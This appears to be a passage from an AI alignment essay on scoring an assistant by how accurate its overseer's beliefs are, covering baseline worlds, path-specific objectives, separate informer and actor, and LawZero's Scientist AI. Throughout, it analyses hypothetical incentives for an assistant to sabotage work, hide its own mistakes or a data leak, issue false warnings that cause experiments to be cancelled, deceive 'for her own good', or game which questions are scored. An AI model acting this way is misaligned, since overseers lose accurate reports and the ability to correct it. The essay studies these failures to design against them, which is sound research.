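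A defender could answer that people who understand the past can work out the future for themselves. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar idea for an AI model that learns only from a fixed set of past data. It requires every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event, for example because the same laws of physics govern both. But people may fail to draw the right conclusion, and the past can be a poor guide to how the assistant itself will behave. If it obeys for a hundred nights with limited permissions, that is weak evidence about what it will do on its first night with full permissions.

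The designer could try to include the future again by scoring the overseer's beliefs about a plan that the assistant files in advance. Whether the plan includes a backup, for example, is settled once the plan is filed. But the assistant can write the plan the overseer expects, and it can later depart from that plan without affecting the score.

### Scoring against a baseline world

Another fix is to score the overseer's beliefs against what would have happened if a baseline policy, a fixed rule for choosing actions, had acted in the assistant's place. For the migration, the baseline could be a trusted older program that does the same job. If x̄ is the outcome under the baseline, the loss is (b − x̄)², and the assistant can't change x̄.

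Suppose the baseline program would fail with a chance of 0.1. If the overseer ignores all reports, her expected loss is 0.58 whether the assistant works normally or sabotages the migration, so sabotage doesn't raise its accuracy reward and lowers its task reward by 0.9. Informing her still lowers the loss to 0.09. Scoring her beliefs against the baseline also protects the ten experiments, provided the baseline is to run them. If the assistant cancels them and tells her, her credences fall to 0 and her expected loss rises from 2.5 to 5.

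Problems arise when the assistant has a good reason to change something. Suppose it looks after a clinic's supplies. The cooling in cabinet A has failed, so the assistant rightly moves the medicine to cabinet B. Under the baseline, the medicine would have stayed in A. The overseer starts with a credence of 0.95 in the proposition "the medicine is in cabinet A".

| What the assistant tells her | Her credence that it is in A | Loss against the baseline | Loss against the actual world |
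|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| That it moved the medicine to B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Telling her the truth reduces the assistant's reward by almost exactly λ. If finding the medicine is worth 1 to her, and the assistant shares that reward, it tells her only when λ is below about 1 and otherwise lets her search the wrong cabinet.

The same scoring discourages the assistant from admitting mistakes. Suppose it has accidentally damaged the new database, so tonight's migration is certain to fail. If the overseer still has a credence of 0.1 in failure, her expected loss against the baseline is 0.09. Telling her about the damage would lead her to step in, but it would also raise her credence to 1 and her expected loss to 0.9, so the assistant would get a lower reward for telling her.

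Rewording the proposition doesn't help much. She could correctly believe both that the medicine is in B and that it would have been in A if the assistant had left it alone. If the list contains only the second belief, the assistant no longer loses reward by telling her where the medicine is, but it no longer gains any either.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the use of baselines. Its method is for "delicate" parts of the environment, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Designers may not know which beliefs an AI should encourage, but they can remove its incentive to influence what the person believes.

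A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action that travel along permitted paths. The designer picks a default action and works out how the delicate part would have developed under it. The reward calculation uses those values for the delicate part, while everything else responds to the agent's actual action.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which clears the path but earns no reward itself. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate rewards as if the person stayed put. Pushing then gains nothing, because the short way remains blocked in the calculation, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

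If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the clear path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. A penalty of 11 for pushing would also have worked, but Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

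The designer has to choose what values to give the delicate part of the world. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy policy, using a rule for how that part usually changes, or holding it at its present value. In each case, the values must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive returns.

Holding the servers as they are means the migration never happens, so "tonight's migration will fail" has no useful answer. A rule based on the last four migrations, three of which failed, would put the chance of failure at 0.75. The overseer's expected loss would then be 0.19 at her present credence of 0.8 and 0.61 at the correct credence of 0.1, so the assistant would lose reward by correcting her. To get the right answer, the designer needs to simulate a trusted policy on tonight's actual servers, but may know less about those servers than the assistant does. Experiments alone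 can't supply the answer in general, because identifying effects along separate paths over several time steps requires further assumptions.

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three choices on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated visitors' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty to the site. Each version slowed the change in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Interests still drifted, since even random recommendations change them somewhat in that simulation. The method therefore also needs the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. For example, an assistant that skips a check to save time can ruin a migration even if this earns it no accuracy reward.

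If the designer treats every outcome as delicate, the medicine problem returns. The designer could instead treat only the migration as delicate and score beliefs about the medicine against the actual world. The assistant would then gain by telling the overseer that it had moved the medicine. But if λ were high enough, on a day when it couldn't reach her it would leave the medicine in the broken cabinet, just as it left the server-room door unlocked.

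A better approach counts accuracy when the assistant chooses what to tell the overseer, but not when it decides whether to move the medicine. Once the assistant has moved the medicine, the location is settled, so the designer can score the message against the actual world. The assistant then moves the medicine because the cooling has failed, and tells the overseer because that makes her belief accurate. This works only if the assistant ignores the later accuracy reward when deciding whether to move the medicine.

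### When her beliefs also set the task

An overseer's beliefs can appear elsewhere in the diagram if the assistant learns its goals from her feedback:

action → her beliefs → reward function → reward

In this diagram, the reward function comes from her beliefs, and nobody scores them for accuracy. The assistant may gain by giving her beliefs that lead her to set an easier goal or keep the present one. Suppose she would abandon the migration if she knew that the new database leaks customer records. An assistant rewarded for completed migrations then has a reason to hide the leak. Preventing it from editing the reward function directly would not help, because it can get the same result by changing her beliefs.

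A path-specific objective could treat only some of her beliefs as delicate. If the calculation replaced every belief with its baseline value, nothing she learned from the assistant could improve her feedback. The designer would have to divide her beliefs into a safe part, which the assistant may influence for reward, and a delicate part, which it may not. Beliefs probably cannot be divided this way, because they depend so closely on one another. News that last night's backup failed seems safe to report, but it also changes how much she trusts the assistant, which affects what she asks it to do next.

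An accuracy reward makes this separation harder because its purpose is to reward the assistant for influencing the overseer's beliefs. Developers can avoid part of the problem by using each round of feedback to train a new model, so that the model that influenced her doesn't receive the reward. This method doesn't suit an assistant that has to learn what she wants during the job.

### Separating the informer from the actor

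The designer can also divide the work between two systems. The actor runs the servers and earns only the task reward. The informer sends messages to the overseer and earns only the accuracy reward, scored against what happens. In the migration example, the actor has no reason to sabotage the migration, because it would lose 0.9 and gain nothing. The informer can't touch the servers, so it earns the most by telling the overseer that the chance of failure is 0.1. In the medicine example, the actor moves the medicine and the informer reports the move.

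The separation has to hold during training as well. If both systems share one neural network, the accuracy reward adjusts the network that also chooses the actions. The reward can also affect the actor if developers test many pairs of systems and keep those whose overseers are most accurate, because this favours actors that behave predictably or as people expect. Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect when they kept the best-scoring learners.

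The informer also needs its own access to the servers. An actor rewarded only for its task can have a motive for benevolent deception, and an informer that depends on the actor's reports will leave out whatever they leave out.

Even a perfectly separate informer can change events, because the overseer acts on its advice. Suppose she cancels any experiment that she thinks has no chance of success. If the informer honestly reports a 50% chance for each of the ten experiments, she runs them, and her expected loss is 2.5. If it tells her that all ten have no chance, she cancels them. None of them succeeds, as she expected, so her loss is zero and nobody finds out that the advice was false.

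A single assistant gave up task reward by cancelling the experiments, so cancelling was worthwhile only when λ exceeded 2. The informer has no task reward to give up, so it prefers the false warning at any positive λ. Giving it a share of the task reward would discourage the false warning, but would also bring back the motive to mislead her for her own good.

The designer could instead score the informer on the beliefs of a reader who can't affect the experiments. On a few randomly chosen days, the message would go only to this reader, and the overseer would see it after the results were in. Calling all ten experiments hopeless would then give an expected loss of 5, compared with 2.5 for the honest report. But the overseer would have to do without the message on those days, and the informer must not be able to tell which days they are. The reader would also have to understand messages much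 as the overseer does, since otherwise the informer would learn to explain things in a way that suits the reader rather than the overseer.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, a design from the Montreal non-profit LawZero, similarly separates prediction from action. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a system that has no goals and can only compute the probabilities of answers to questions. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into an estimator that supplies the probabilities and a generator that suggests hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to assess. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the design a bet that growing capability can go into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended agency. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans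 to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Bengio and colleagues call the forecasting component the Predictor. Only the scaffold, the surrounding program that calls the Predictor and other tools, acts. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold proposes deploying a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. A safety check called the Guardrail blocks an output if the Predictor estimates that the output would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

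The developers train the Predictor on past data that separates facts from claims. If a supplier said in May that a tool was secure, the data records only that the supplier said so, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the tool is secure. This is meant to stop it from imitating what people say. It is trained to give the probability that follows from the data and a broad set of starting assumptions. Training never rewards it for what happens after someone acts on its answer, a property that Bengio and colleagues call "consequence invariance". An informer trained this way would earn no reward for frightening the overseer into cancelling her experiments.

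In one of the paper's examples, an object moves left or right one step at a time, and any forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 that it will move right comes true. A predictor with a goal could use its forecasts to steer the object to a chosen spot. The formal version of consequence-invariance rules this out for a spot on one side of the starting point, because the predictor would have to steer equally toward the mirror-image spot on the other side. A consequence-invariant predictor could still steer the object back to the start, which treats both sides alike, by forecasting 0.25 whenever the object is to the right and 0.75 whenever it is to the left. Each such move has an uncertainty term of about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. The formal property therefore allows some simplifying, although the training doesn't reward the Predictor for it.

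Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a capable predictor might learn to influence the world anyway. They reply that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that there is no reason for training to produce them. They prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours any of them, multiplied by the factor by which training might increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small but do not measure them, and they acknowledge that consequence-invariant training is hard to verify from a model's behaviour.

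The reply also depends on how people choose between models. Bengio and colleagues allow later training runs to use data from after release, but they forbid developers to choose between versions by their errors after release, because that would favour versions whose forecasts were self-fulfilling. Customers may still choose this way even if developers don't, since a forecaster's record is the obvious reason to keep or replace it.

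Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. To deal with this, Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the estimator how probable an event would be if its published answer were q, for various values of q, but they say that getting accurate answers is an open problem. Even with accurate answers, several forecasts may be consistent with their own effects. In the bank run example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate if published. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing among such forecasts without regard to the consequences, for example by taking the one that commits least about the future. If that means the one closest to one half, it is 0.6, and a run is more likely than not. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose by explicit rules that people can audit, including safety, which would favour 0.1. Their approach seems better for the bank's customers, but it makes the scaffold responsible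 for deciding what happens.

Bengio and colleagues say the Predictor's design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a model might hold information that it can't express in words. Their safety argument also doesn't cover agents that other people build around the Predictor. The training doesn't reward human understanding either. If the Predictor correctly puts the chance of failure at 0.1 and the overseer ignores it, her credence stays at 0.8, and the Predictor has no incentive to explain itself better.

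### The path through the list of questions

Selection uses a different path, which none of these repairs cuts by itself:

action → list of propositions → accuracy reward

When the list contains only settled facts and the score is an average, the assistant can still pad the list with easy ones.

Scoring the overseer's beliefs against a baseline world stops the assistant from changing the correct answers, but it gives the assistant a new way to avoid being scored, because the assistant can still affect which questions come up. Suppose the assistant sets up a server that would not exist in the baseline world. The proposition "Outsiders can't read the files on the new server" then has no answer in that world. If the designer drops such propositions, the assistant can keep the overseer's errors out of the score by moving the relevant work to new machines.

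A designer using path-specific objectives could treat the list of questions itself as delicate and use the questions that would have come up under the default policy. This removes the assistant's incentive to change the list. But if the assistant finds a security flaw that the default policy would have missed, the list has no question about that flaw, so the assistant earns no accuracy reward for reporting it.

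Separating the informer from the actor still lets the informer choose which subjects to report, so it can fill its messages with ones the overseer will easily get right. Drawing questions at random from a long list fixed in advance, as in Armstrong's exam, would prevent this, but only for questions that someone thought to include. Scientist AI answers the questions that people or the scaffold put to it, so they choose the subjects. An overseer who asks only about the migration won't hear about a flaw in other software, even if the Predictor is honest.
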